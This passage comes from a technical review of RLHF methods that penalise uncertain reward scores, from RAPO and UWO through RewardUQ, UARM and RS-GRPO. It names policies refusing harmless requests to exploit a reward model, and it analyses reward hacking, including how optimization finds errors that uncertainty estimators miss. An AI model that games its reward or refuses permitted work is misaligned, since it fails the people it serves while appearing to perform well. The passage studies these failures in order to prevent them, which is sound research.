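| Pythia-1.4B, UWO | 15.7% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 26.3% | 37.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B, RAPO | 14.8% | 16.3% | 18.7% | 21.5% | 24.7% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary PPO made the model worse in more than half of runs once the policy could move 4 nats, while RAPO almost never did. On Pythia-1.4B, RAPO had no clear advantage at radii of 0.5 and 1, but it cut the risk of making the model worse by about a third at a radius of 8. Banerjee and colleagues trained only the last two blocks of Pythia, which limits the directions in which the policy can move. In their simulations, such limits mattered more than the choice of trust region.

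The precision of these figures is hard to judge because the sample size is unclear. The appendix text gives 20 samples for Qwen, a table beside it gives 60 to 69, and most of the published percentages are impossible with any of those counts. All thirty percentages would fit a count of 600. A gap between 5% and 64% would be convincing even with 20 samples, but the smaller differences on Pythia may be due to chance.

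The sweep only partly addresses the objection that cautious policies move less. Banerjee and colleagues rescaled the RAPO scores to the same overall size as the ordinary ones, so dividing by the variance did not by itself weaken the reward relative to the KL penalty. Ordinary PPO at the tightest radius still has five to six times the risk of RAPO at any radius of 1 or more. For distance alone to explain this gap, the RAPO policies would have had to stay well within 0.5 nats even when they were allowed 8.

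RAPO's runs on Qwen may never have gone beyond 0.4 nats. A radius is only an upper limit, so such runs would contribute the same final checkpoint to every column, and the measured risk would be nearly flat across the radii, as it is. The risk would also be flat if RAPO had moved the policy a long way in a safe direction.

Policies that had barely moved could also produce a low measured risk by luck. Banerjee and colleagues measured the starting model's gold reward in a single pass over the 128 prompts. If that measurement was about 1.6 standard errors too low, some 95% of unchanged policies would count as improvements. The KL divergence and average gold reward of each group of policies would show whether the policies had barely moved, but the paper reports neither. So the 2026 runs show that RAPO ends below the starting reward less often, but they cannot show whether it is less aggressive.

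### Fewer heads in the ensemble

Banerjee and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment with smaller ensembles. RAPO's risk at a radius of 0.5 rose from 7.0% with twenty heads to 17.0% with ten and 21.5% with five. They conclude that RAPO remains the safest method at every size, and the table supports that.

These results do not show that poorer variance estimates caused the rise in RAPO's risk. Ordinary PPO does not use the variance, so the size of the ensemble should not affect it, yet its risk at the same radius also rose, from 27.7% to 42.7% and 48.2%. Something else must have differed between the experiments, perhaps which heads supplied the rewards, and that difference may account for much of RAPO's rise too.

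### Why subtracting the variance did so little

UWO is nearly indistinguishable from ordinary PPO in these runs, although Coste and colleagues found that it improved their final policies. Part of the explanation is that the two methods differ. Coste and colleagues subtracted the variance from the average of five reward models, whereas Banerjee and colleagues subtracted it from the score of one head. The second method therefore lacks the averaging, which accounted for much of the benefit in several ensemble experiments.

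The penalty may also have been too small. Banerjee and colleagues took the multiplier of 0.1 from the earlier work, but a multiplier's effect depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. If the scores double, their variance quadruples, so the same multiplier makes the penalty twice as large relative to the reward. A multiplier that worked with one ensemble can therefore be far too small or far too large for another.

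The experiments also measured different outcomes. Coste and colleagues compared the quality of the final policy with that of one trained on a single reward model. A penalty that turned a large loss into a small one would do well on that measure but would not change degradation risk, which counts small and large losses the same.

In the Qwen results, ordinary PPO's risk climbed to 64% as the radius grew, so the policies were overoptimizing, but UWO lowered the risk by only two points. This doesn't fit the explanation that the policies had moved too little for pessimism to help, as in the simulations with small steps. If RAPO's success is real, the variance estimates must also have had some value, because it and UWO used the same ones.

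### A reward model that outputs its own spread

Both Banerjee papers take σ² from several heads or from a judge's range. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a single reward model to output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. They replaced the fixed score in the Bradley–Terry formula with a normal distribution and averaged the formula over it:

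P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = E[1/(1 + exp(−z))], with z ~ N(μ₁ − μ₂, σ₁² + σ₂²)

Fitting this model to ordinary comparisons determines both the mean and the spread, σ. Training shrinks σ when the means rank a pair correctly, because a smaller σ makes the observed choice more probable, and widens it when they rank the pair wrongly.

Sun and colleagues do not use σ itself as the penalty. They measure how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other recent responses:

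overlap = √(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for well-separated ones. The policy receives μ minus 10 times its average overlap.

This penalty has an odd side effect. Suppose all the other responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

| Response | Mean | Standard deviation | Overlap | Reward after penalty |
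|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | −10.0 |
| High and certain | 4 | 1 | 0.14 | 2.6 |
| High and uncertain | 4 | 3 | 0.52 | −1.2 |
| Low and certain | −4 | 1 | 0.14 | −5.4 |

Of two high-scoring responses, the more uncertain one gets a lower adjusted score, as it should under a cautious method. But a response rated poor with low uncertainty ends up above the typical one, because the penalty falls on any response that resembles the rest. The penalty also widens the lead of a response with an unusually high mean, which is a mistake if that mean is an overestimate and σ doesn't reflect the error. The effect weakens when the other responses have more varied means.

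In training it nevertheless worked better than the alternatives. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO on prompts from a public dataset of assistant conversations. GPT-4o-mini compared the answers with GPT-4o's, in random order. The untrained policy won 14.6% of these comparisons. The table shows when each method reached its highest win rate:

| Reward | Step of the peak | Highest win rate |
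|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble of five, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Ensemble of five, WCO | 896 | 50.3% |
| Ensemble of five, UWO | 896 | 47.8% |
| Several heads, with the lowest score given extra weight | 832 | 40.7% |
| Single model trained on extra, constructed comparisons | 576 | 49.2% |
| Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the decline by 256 steps but reached about the same peak as a single reward model. This helps reconcile the conflicting results on UWO, because a comparison late in training would have favoured it but a comparison between the best checkpoints would not.

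The probabilistic model's peak was 5.6 points higher than the single reward model's. Its advantage in timing is smaller than it looks, because every step in the table is a multiple of 64. If Sun and colleagues evaluated the policies every 64 steps, the probabilistic model lasted one evaluation longer than the ensembles.

Without the penalty, the policy did about as well as one trained on an ordinary reward model, so the improvement came from the penalty and not from more accurate scores. With a weight of 50 instead of 10, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. Using σ directly gave worse results than using the overlap. Sun and colleagues tried several weights for their own method but took the weight for UWO from earlier work, which gave their method an advantage. They describe no repeated runs, so a fair amount of the 5.6 points could be due to chance.

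Sun and colleagues show that the policy trained on the ordinary reward model refused harmless requests, while the one trained with the penalty answered them. Refusal is a plausible way to exploit a reward model that has learned to score safe responses highly, since a refusal looks safe whatever the request.

### Discounting uncertain responses within a group

Uncertain reward scores can also do harm in GRPO because it compares each response with the group's average, so one extreme score distorts the comparison for all the others. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers to a request for a brief tip. The reward model scores a good answer 8 and a long, repetitive one 20. The group average is 9, so GRPO makes the good answer less likely (an advantage of −0.15) and the repetitive one much more likely (+1.66).

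Their method, UARM, trains the reward model to predict quantiles of the reward instead of a single value. It uses the median as the score. On held-out data it then chooses how many neighbouring quantile bands to combine so that the resulting range contains the true rating 90% of the time, a procedure called conformal prediction. The width of the range gives a noise variance for each response. UARM subtracts the average noise from the variance of the group's scores to estimate the "signal", the variance due to real differences in quality, and uses the advantage

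signal/(signal + noise of this response) × (score − group average)/√signal

A response with a very wide range gets an advantage near zero, as a very uncertain response does under RAPO.

UARM still gives the good answer a negative advantage, because its formula uses the ordinary group average, which the repetitive answer pulls up to 9. Suppose the range for the repetitive answer is 20 points wide and the other three ranges are negligible. The repetitive answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.19, as intended. But subtracting the noise leaves a much smaller signal to divide by, so the good answer's advantage falls from −0.15 to −0.38, and the policy moves away from it faster than it would without UARM. An average that gave less weight to uncertain scores would avoid this.

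The conversion from width to noise also seems to be wrong. For a normal distribution, a 90% range is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, but the formula divides the width by only 1.645, which doubles the standard deviation and quadruples the noise variance. With the correct factor, the good answer's advantage in the example would be −0.17, much closer to GRPO's, and the repetitive answer's would be 0.90.

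Despite the title, Pan and colleagues report no training runs with their method, so its effect on the stability of GRPO is untested. They mention less reward hacking and better alignment in the abstract, but they tested only the reward model, UARM, on three datasets of ratings and left policy training to future work. They compared UARM with methods such as ensembles and other conformal procedures by having each select the half of the test responses it was most certain about. UARM predicted the ratings of its half best, explaining 54%, 79% and 98.5% of the variance on the three datasets, against 53%, 77% and 95.5% for the strongest alternatives.

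### Three meanings of "stable"

"Stability" means three different things in these experiments. The first is stability across seeds, meaning that repeated training runs give similar results. The 2025 Banerjee experiment measured this and found a large improvement. The second is stability over time, meaning that quality doesn't start to fall as optimization continues. Sun and colleagues and most of the ensemble studies measured this. The third is stability relative to the reference policy, meaning that training seldom leaves the model worse than before. The 2026 runs measured this across reward heads with the PPO seed held fixed, so they don't measure variation between seeds.

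A method can have one of these properties without the others. Mistral's results with Gemini 1.5 Flash varied less under the variance-aware method, but about 40% of the policies were still no better than the starting model. Sun and colleagues' ensembles lasted longer than a single reward model but did not reach a clearly better peak. A method that hardly changed the model would be useless, even though its results would be repeatable and never decline.

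Which property matters depends on what the developer can check. If she has a trustworthy measure of quality, she can stop training at the peak, and a later decline wastes only computing time. She can also train several policies and keep the best, so variation between seeds may even help her, and she can keep the starting model if all of them are worse. Without such a measure, she has to accept whatever the last run produced, so degradation risk is the property she most needs to know. It is also the hardest to estimate, because the estimate requires the true reward, which she lacks.

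## Tests of whether the uncertainty estimates track error

UWO subtracts the estimated variance from a response's reward, and RAPO divides by it. Both help only if the estimate is high where the reward model is wrong. If a bad response gets a high score and a low variance, training will still favour it.

### What each estimator can detect

The most direct method is to measure how much the scores of separate reward models differ. This can't reveal errors that all the models share, such as the bias toward lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

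Disagreement among several heads on one network can also miss errors, because the heads all compute their scores from the same representation, the list of numbers into which the network turns a response. The heads can disagree about how much a feature matters only if the network represents that feature. Suppose a network has never learned to distinguish real citations from invented ones. Two answers that differ only in this respect get the same representation, so each head gives both the same score, and the invented citations don't increase the disagreement between heads.

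A Bayesian last layer calculates uncertainty with a formula instead of using the heads. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of estimators, uses the same form as Zhang and colleagues' estimate, √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z) for a response with representation z. But it builds the matrix H from the difference between the two responses in each training pair, not from single responses.

The formula therefore no longer treats a feature as well covered when both responses in every pair shared it. But it can now overstate the uncertainty of a single response, as a naive penalty does in Zhu and colleagues' two-response example, because it also counts features that all the candidates share. Replacing z with the difference between two candidates' representations avoids both problems.

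Dropout switches off a random part of a network. Scoring the same response several times with different parts switched off gives a spread of scores from one trained model. *RewardUQ* applies 20 random masks to the representation just before the output layer. The spread depends partly on the fraction of values switched off, which the developer chooses, so more preference data won't necessarily shrink it. Like the heads and the Bayesian layer, dropout applied here can't reveal a distinction that the representation lacks.

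Another method measures how unfamiliar a response is, without using the reward scores. A developer trains a second network to predict the reward model's representation of ordinary responses, and treats a large prediction error as a sign that a response is unusual. This can flag a strange response even when every reward model would overrate it. But it misses errors on ordinary responses, such as when the reward model overrates confident answers because annotators habitually preferred a confident tone. It also penalises good answers for being original.

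### Heads that disagree about scores but agree about preferences

Banerjee and colleagues measured how much ten heads disagreed on RewardBench, a public set of prompts that each come with an accepted and a rejected response. Rewards were on a scale from 1 to 20. The table gives the variance across the heads, first for the accepted response's score and then for the accepted score minus the rejected one.

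| Type of prompt | Score, median | Score, mean | Difference, median | Difference, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 4.22 | 1.38 | 2.37 |
| Chat, hard | 4.53 | 4.95 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 5.56 | 0.85 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 4.71 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

A variance of 4 means that a typical head is 2 points from the average, but most of this disagreement has no bearing on which response is better. If the heads' errors on the two reasoning responses were unrelated and equally large, the variance of the difference in scores would be about 9.4. The measured variance averages 0.09, about 1% of that, so a head that scores one response 2 points too high evidently scores the other about 2 points too high as well.

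*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this happens. The Bradley–Terry model ignores any constant added to all the scores for a prompt, so high variance across reward models may mean only that they settled on different constants.

This affects RAPO, which divides by the variance of single scores. Suppose these constants add 4.6 to the variance of every response's score for a given prompt, and the remaining variance is 0.05 for one response and 0.5 for another. If the two parts are independent, the total variances are 4.65 and 5.1, so RAPO treats the responses almost alike, although the variance that matters is ten times as large for the second. The twenty-head ensemble in the PPO experiments used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which doesn't remove such constants.

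The ten models in Banerjee and colleagues' study are linear heads on one frozen network, although the paper describes them as independently trained. They first trained a whole 2-billion-parameter network with one head on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then added nine heads, froze everything below them, and trained only the heads' 20,480 parameters. This stage took 7 hours, compared with 51 for the first. Disagreement among the heads can't reveal errors in the representation they share.

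Some of their disagreement may also be left over from the random starting weights. At the stated learning rate, 2,060 training steps can move each weight by only about 0.01, no more than the usual size of a starting weight in such a layer.

A small variance in the difference also doesn't mean that the heads are right. The difference between a linear head's scores for two responses depends only on how their representations differ. If the network represents a correct proof and a subtly wrong one almost identically, every head will give them nearly the same score, and the variance of the difference will be tiny too. The heads disagree less about preferences on the hard chat prompts than on the ordinary ones. Banerjee and colleagues didn't compare this disagreement with the heads' mistakes, so the table can't show whether the heads disagree more when they are wrong.

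### Comparing estimators on the same test

*RewardUQ* makes that comparison for four estimators: twenty small heads on a frozen network, eight LoRA adapters, dropout in a DPO-trained model, and a Bayesian last layer. The ETH Zurich team trained them on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench. The underlying networks were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Some were general-purpose, and another team had already trained the others as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs.

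Each estimator gives every response a range, its score plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty. If the ranges of the two responses don't overlap, the prediction counts as confident. The team combines confidence and accuracy in a ranking score:

(confident and right)/(right + 0.2 · wrong) − (confident and wrong)/(wrong + 0.2 · right)

Here are three invented reward models, each tested on 1,000 comparisons:

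| Reward model | Confident among right predictions | Confident among wrong predictions | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, useful ranges | 600 of 800 | 50 of 200 | 0.58 |
| 80% accurate, always confident | 800 of 800 | 200 of 200 | 0.40 |
| 90% accurate, always confident | 900 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 0.62 |

At equal accuracy, the score is higher when a model's ranges separate right from wrong predictions. But the third model scores highest although it has no usable uncertainty estimate and makes twice as many confident mistakes as the first. A developer who wants to penalise uncertain rewards should therefore check confident mistakes separately.

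The team also measured calibration. A reward model is calibrated if, among the responses it gives an 80% chance of being preferred, 80% are preferred. When the model predicts a range of probabilities, the measure counts only how far the true frequency falls outside that range, so a very wide range always passes. The ranking score makes up for this because a model with very wide ranges seldom makes confident predictions.

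No estimator was best in every setting. The Bayesian last layer ranked highest in most, but did worse than the twenty heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. The starting network mattered more than the choice between these two methods. Both rely on a fixed representation and did much better on networks already trained as reward models. On general-purpose networks, they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which adapt the network itself. The ETH Zurich team points out that most earlier studies started from general-purpose networks.

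Making the network larger brought diminishing returns, which the team attributes to overconfidence in larger models. The share of confident, correct predictions rose faster than the share of confident mistakes fell. Nearly all methods were reasonably well calibrated, with predicted and actual frequencies differing by less than 10 percentage points on average.

These rankings also depend on the chosen width of the ranges, which extend 2 units of uncertainty either way for the heads and dropout but only 0.5 for the Bayesian layer. With wider ranges, the Bayesian layer would have made fewer confident predictions, both right and wrong.

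The team left out policy training because the details of PPO or DPO could obscure the quality of the estimates. This makes the comparison cleaner, but RewardBench consists of fixed responses that were not optimized to score well. An estimator could rank first on them and still fail once a policy starts optimizing against it.

### Prediction error as a penalty

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a familiarity penalty under some optimization, using best-of-N. Earlier researchers had used the same signal to encourage exploration, by rewarding an agent for reaching situations that its predictor handled badly. Yu and colleagues reverse the sign:

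1. Sample answers from the policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to training questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.
2. Run the answers through the reward model and record its representation of each one at an intermediate layer.
3. Train a smaller network to predict those representations.
4. For each new candidate, subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward, after putting both on a common scale.

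The method requires no human labels and leaves the reward model unchanged. Yu and colleagues drew up to 512 candidates per question and checked the chosen answer against the correct one. They also used the same GSM8K-trained predictor on MATH-500, which has harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. Each table cell gives the best accuracy at any number of candidates (N), then the accuracy at N = 512.

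| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty reduced the decline in accuracy from 7.7 percentage points to 1.5 and raised peak accuracy by about 3 points. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy rises monotonically with N, which doesn't fit the remaining 1.5-point decline. Their headline gain of 15.5% compares the cautious method's peak accuracy with the plain method's final accuracy. When both methods are compared at N = 512, the gain is 9.6 points, or 13%.

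The penalty also helped on the two benchmarks that the predictor had never seen, but there it worked best without the reward. A penalty that only corrected the reward's errors would be useless alone, so it must also be picking up something that good answers have in common. One example suggests that this may be brevity or use of the required format. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer in the wrong format first out of 1,000. The penalty moved that answer to 996th place and favoured a short, correct one in the right format.

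Many BigBench-Hard questions offer a few options, so an accuracy of 1.7% is well below what guessing should achieve. The reward model was probably selecting answers that the automatic marker couldn't parse. Some of the penalty's benefit may therefore come from enforcing a format, which would help less with open-ended requests.

At N = 512, the best accuracy was 81.0% when the predictor had to match the reward model and 74.9% when it had to match a randomly initialised network. A more powerful predictor halved the prediction error on its training task, but peak accuracy fell from around 82% to 80%. Yu and colleagues think it had become good at predicting unfamiliar answers too. A developer therefore can't choose the predictor by its training loss.

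The predictor is trained on the policy's typical answers, which may differ from the reward model's training data. If that data included few maths answers, a typical maths answer can have a low prediction error and an unreliable reward. Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified linear setting, where the loss from ordinary selection grows like √(log N) while the cautious method's loss stays bounded. But they assume that the reward is exactly right in familiar directions and wrong only in unfamiliar ones, so the proof doesn't cover familiar answers with unreliable rewards.

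### When training searches for the estimate's mistakes

The main objection to all these estimators is that optimization looks for the responses on which they fail. Write the reward as true quality plus error. After a penalty, the policy maximises

true quality + (error − λ · uncertainty)

With the uncertainty penalty, a response gets an undeservedly high score if the reward model greatly overestimates its reward and the estimated uncertainty is small. The penalty has removed the errors that are easier to detect, and optimization selects for those that remain.

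Suppose the reward model greatly overrates 1% of responses, and an estimator flags 99% of these. On an ordinary test set that would be an excellent result. One response in 10,000 is still both overrated and unflagged, and if it scores above every good answer, best-of-N will pick it whenever it appears:

| Number of samples | Chance of an overrated response | Chance of one that is also unflagged |
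|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 512 | 99% | 5% |
| 12,500 | about 100% | 71% |
| 60,000 | about 100% | 99.8% |

The estimator appears to work with the 512 samples that Yu and colleagues used, but it usually fails with the 12,500 that Coste and colleagues used. PPO can be worse because once it finds a response that makes the estimator fail, it makes similar responses more likely, so later samples contain many more of them.

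Calibration is averaged over a test set, so good calibration doesn't answer the objection. Jin and colleagues' guarantee requires the margins to hold for every action at once, including the one that optimization picks. The prediction intervals that Pan and colleagues use have a coverage guarantee, but only for responses like those in the calibration data, and a policy moves away from these as it trains.

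Penalties can still help despite this objection. In the example, the policy needs a hundred times as many samples to find a mistake it can exploit, and a developer may stop long before then. Zhai and colleagues' penalised policies, for instance, did not overoptimise during their runs. A KL penalty also limits the search, which may be why Coste and colleagues' WCO needed one in PPO. But the estimator will do better in a test on ordinary responses than it does during training.

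### Fresh labels and stronger judges

Developers can keep refreshing the reward model by collecting judgements on what the policy currently writes and retraining both the reward model and the uncertainty estimate on them. Responses that exploited the old reward model then become training examples, and the policy has to find new mistakes to exploit. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* updated its reward models and policies with fresh human feedback roughly once a week.

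Uncertainty estimates can help choose which responses to label, and *RewardUQ* lists several studies that use them this way. But labelling only uncertain responses would miss those that exploit the reward model and have low estimated uncertainty, so the developer also needs to label some high-scoring responses with low uncertainty. New labels correct only the errors that annotators notice. If annotators, like the reward model, rate confident prose too highly, retraining on their labels will reinforce that error.

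Xu and colleagues send uncertain cases to a stronger judge, a language model that reasons before giving a verdict, instead of penalising them. A penalty makes the policy avoid an uncertain answer even if it is good, whereas a judge can check whether the answer is good. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where a pleasing style can hide a mistake in content, the judge DeepSeek-R1 picked the better response 78.9% of the time. A leading 8-billion-parameter reward model did so 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. But the judge is many times slower than the reward model, too slow to assess every response during training.

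The reward model reads two responses together and predicts the gap in quality between them, which avoids the arbitrary constants in single scores. Its last layer is a Gaussian process, closely related to a Bayesian last layer, applied to the representation of the whole comparison. The model outputs the predicted gap, which shows how evenly people would split between the responses, and an uncertainty, which shows how far the comparison lies from the training data. The system uses only the uncertainty to decide whether to call the stronger judge, since that judge can't settle a pair on which people disagree.

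Xu and colleagues calculate a response's advantage for policy training by averaging the predicted gaps between it and every other response in its group. When a comparison's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, they replace the predicted gap with the judge's verdict (better, worse or tied). The number of comparisons grows quickly with group size. There are 28 pairs in a group of 8 responses, and there would be 2,016 in a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*.

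Xu and colleagues also tested directly whether their uncertainty estimates track error. Accuracy fell as uncertainty rose on both RewardBench (p < 10⁻²⁹) and RM-Bench (p < 10⁻¹³⁶). These p-values show that the trend is real but not that it is strong. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, so a rank correlation of only about −0.2 would give the p-value reported for it. Uncertainty was also higher on both benchmarks than on the preference dataset used to train the reward model, as it should be if it measures unfamiliarity.

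Even a weak signal was useful for deciding when to call the judge. Xu and colleagues compared sending uncertain pairs to the judge with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the same judge. Sending the uncertain pairs gave higher accuracy on the benchmarks and better policies after training, and this difference came from the uncertainty estimate.

Sending cases to a judge reduces the harm from false alarms, because a good but unusual answer gets a second assessment instead of a penalty, but it doesn't help with misses, where the reward model is confidently wrong about a pair. The judge never receives those pairs, so a policy that finds them can exploit them just as it would under a penalty. The judge can also be wrong, and Xu and colleagues give its verdicts a high confidence, so its errors enter training at nearly full strength. A developer can look for misses by also sending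 the judge a random sample of the high-scoring pairs on which the reward model is confident. If the judge and the reward model disagree more often as training goes on, the policy has probably found responses that the uncertainty estimate doesn't flag.

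## Large training runs in practice, and what caution costs

In experiments so far, researchers have mostly used uncertainty penalties to train policies with 7 billion parameters or fewer, far below the 671 billion of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Published accounts of large training runs describe precautions against flawed rewards, but most of these precautions are simpler than an uncertainty penalty. Some researchers argue that training should become less cautious.

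### How developers report limiting reward hacking

DeepSeek avoids learned rewards where it can. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it checks maths answers against known results and runs programs on test cases, because such checks are hard to exploit. It uses a learned reward model for creative writing and other requests that have no definite answer.

For its next model, DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of reasoning training. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this was because the researchers had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

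They still needed learned rewards for general requests, and took several precautions. To build the training data for the helpfulness reward model, they had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. They kept a pair only if the average scores differed by more than 1, which left 66,000 pairs. They also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the dataset to make the reward model less likely to favour long ones.

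The last stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and the researchers used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400. This limit is a form of early stopping, since they found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. In one run they plot, the helpfulness reward keeps rising while the model's performance on Codeforces programming problems falls.

Google DeepMind used a method from the ensemble literature to train Gemma 3, a family of open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback among the rewards used, along with code execution and known answers to maths problems. This method, WARM, merges several reward models into one, so it provides no measure of their disagreement. The description of fine-tuning doesn't give the number of models merged, and the ablations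 focus on architecture and vision, so they don't show how much the averaging helped.

None of these accounts mentions lowering a reward because it is uncertain, but developers may do so without publishing it. *DAPO* (2025), from a team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, complains that developers of leading reasoning models conceal key training details. The team's first attempt to match DeepSeek's result scored 30% on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, against DeepSeek's 47%, and the team suspected that DeepSeek had left out critical details. These accounts also date from December 2024 to March 2025, and developers may train newer models differently.

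### Dropping the KL penalty

*DAPO* removes the KL penalty. It argues that ordinary RLHF aims to adjust a model without moving it far, but a model learning to reason at length has to move a long way, so the restriction is unnecessary. A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate. That matters much less in *DAPO*, where a rule checks the final answer and gives +1 if it is correct and −1 otherwise. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models on very long outputs, also drops the penalty.

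DeepSeek kept a weak KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone. If a correct answer earns 1 point, even moving all the probability onto a response that had a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy (13.8 nats) lowers the reward by only about 0.014 points. The researchers also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run, so the penalty limited how far the policy moved from a recent version of itself, not from the starting model. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the run.

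These results show that training can succeed with little or no KL penalty when answers are checkable, but not that removing the penalty helped. The DAPO team improved its score from 30% to 50% through a series of changes and published the gain from each, but the list doesn't include removing the KL penalty.

One change on that list loosens a limit on how far the policy can move. PPO and GRPO use clipping, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update, usually 20%. A token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise to 1.2%, while a token at 90% is effectively unrestricted. The DAPO team found that the policy's responses to some prompts soon became nearly identical. Raising the upper limit to 28% kept them more varied, and the AIME score went from 36% to 38%.

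The chi-squared penalty of Huang and colleagues is designed to keep rare responses from becoming much more likely, because a reward model trained on the reference policy's responses is least reliable on them. When a rule can reliably recognise a correct answer, the same penalty makes it harder to learn solutions that the starting model seldom finds.

### Optimism about responses the model rarely gives

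In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) make a broader case for moving away from the starting model. Checking a proof is often much easier than writing one, so a model that kept generating new answers and learning from feedback on them might eventually exceed human ability. But it can learn only from the answers it generates.

Ordinary sampling may never produce them. In online DPO, the current policy writes two responses, an annotator chooses the better one, and the policy is refitted to all the comparisons so far. Xie and colleagues construct a problem with only two possible responses, in which the reference policy hardly ever gives the better one. With a probability that doesn't shrink as β does, every policy remains at least 1/8 short of the best achievable objective (reward minus the KL penalty) for

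½ · exp(1/(8β))

rounds. This is about 260 rounds when β is 0.02 and about 134,000 when β is 0.01. The annotator can't prefer a response that never appears.

XPO, a method from Xie and colleagues, compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy in each round, and adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, this term favours those that imply high rewards for responses the reference policy seldom gives. Xie and colleagues prove that XPO can find a nearly optimal policy with a reasonable number of comparisons even if the starting model rarely gives good responses, provided the problem isn't too hard to explore. In what they call a preliminary evaluation, XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly less preference data.

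XPO and χPO are both one-line changes to DPO, but XPO makes training more optimistic and χPO makes it more pessimistic. With XPO, annotators provide new judgements in every round, so they can correct an overestimate of a response. χPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, so nothing corrects an overestimate before the developer releases the policy. A developer could combine the two approaches by exploring optimistically while collecting judgements, then using a pessimistic method to train the policy she intends to release.

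### Risk-seeking training on maths problems

Reinforcement learning can make a model more accurate on its first attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves in many attempts. Researchers measure both with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), training Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO raised its average pass@1 over six maths benchmarks from 9.9% to 11.8%, but lowered its average pass@32 from 27.9% to 21.0%.

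They attribute this to the starting model's strong preference for a few kinds of solution. Training raises a common response's probability faster than a rare one's, so a fairly good common response can crowd out an excellent rare one. In a simulation with 100 arms, the best of which was worth 1, they started the policy at an arm worth 0.6, and ordinary training stayed at 0.6.

Their remedy is to replace the average reward with

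(1/η) · log E[exp(η · r)]

where the average is over the policy's own responses. (The optimistic effective reward has the same form, but averages over possible rewards for a single response.) When η is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. A large positive η brings it close to the highest reward, and a large negative η brings it close to the lowest, which would make the training risk-averse. In the simulation, policies with η of 4 or more reached the best arm. A very high η slows learning down, and for language models Jiang and colleagues recommend 2.

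In GRPO, the change affects only the advantage, which becomes

(1/η) · (exp(η · r)/group average of exp(η · r) − 1)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the policy answers each of two questions 16 times. It is right once on the hard question and 15 times on the easy one. Jiang and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Without that division, ordinary training gives both questions the same total weight, while training with η = 2 gives the hard question five times as much as the easy one. The single correct answer to the hard question then has an advantage of 2.14 instead of 0.94, and the single wrong answer to the easy question is penalised by 0.43 instead of 0.94.

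Jiang and colleagues trained five models with this method, which they called RS-GRPO. The table gives average pass@1, then pass@32, for three of them.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7%, 30.5% | 21.4%, 37.5% | 21.3%, 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9%, 28.7% | 26.6%, 45.3% | 28.6%, 48.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8%, 38.4% | 27.7%, 48.1% | 30.3%, 53.1% |

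Across all the models and training sets tested, pass@32 was about 4 points higher than with GRPO, and pass@1 was about the same or slightly higher. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an earlier method from Mahdavi and colleagues, designed specifically to raise pass@k, did better on pass@32 (51.0%) but worse on pass@1 (26.2%).

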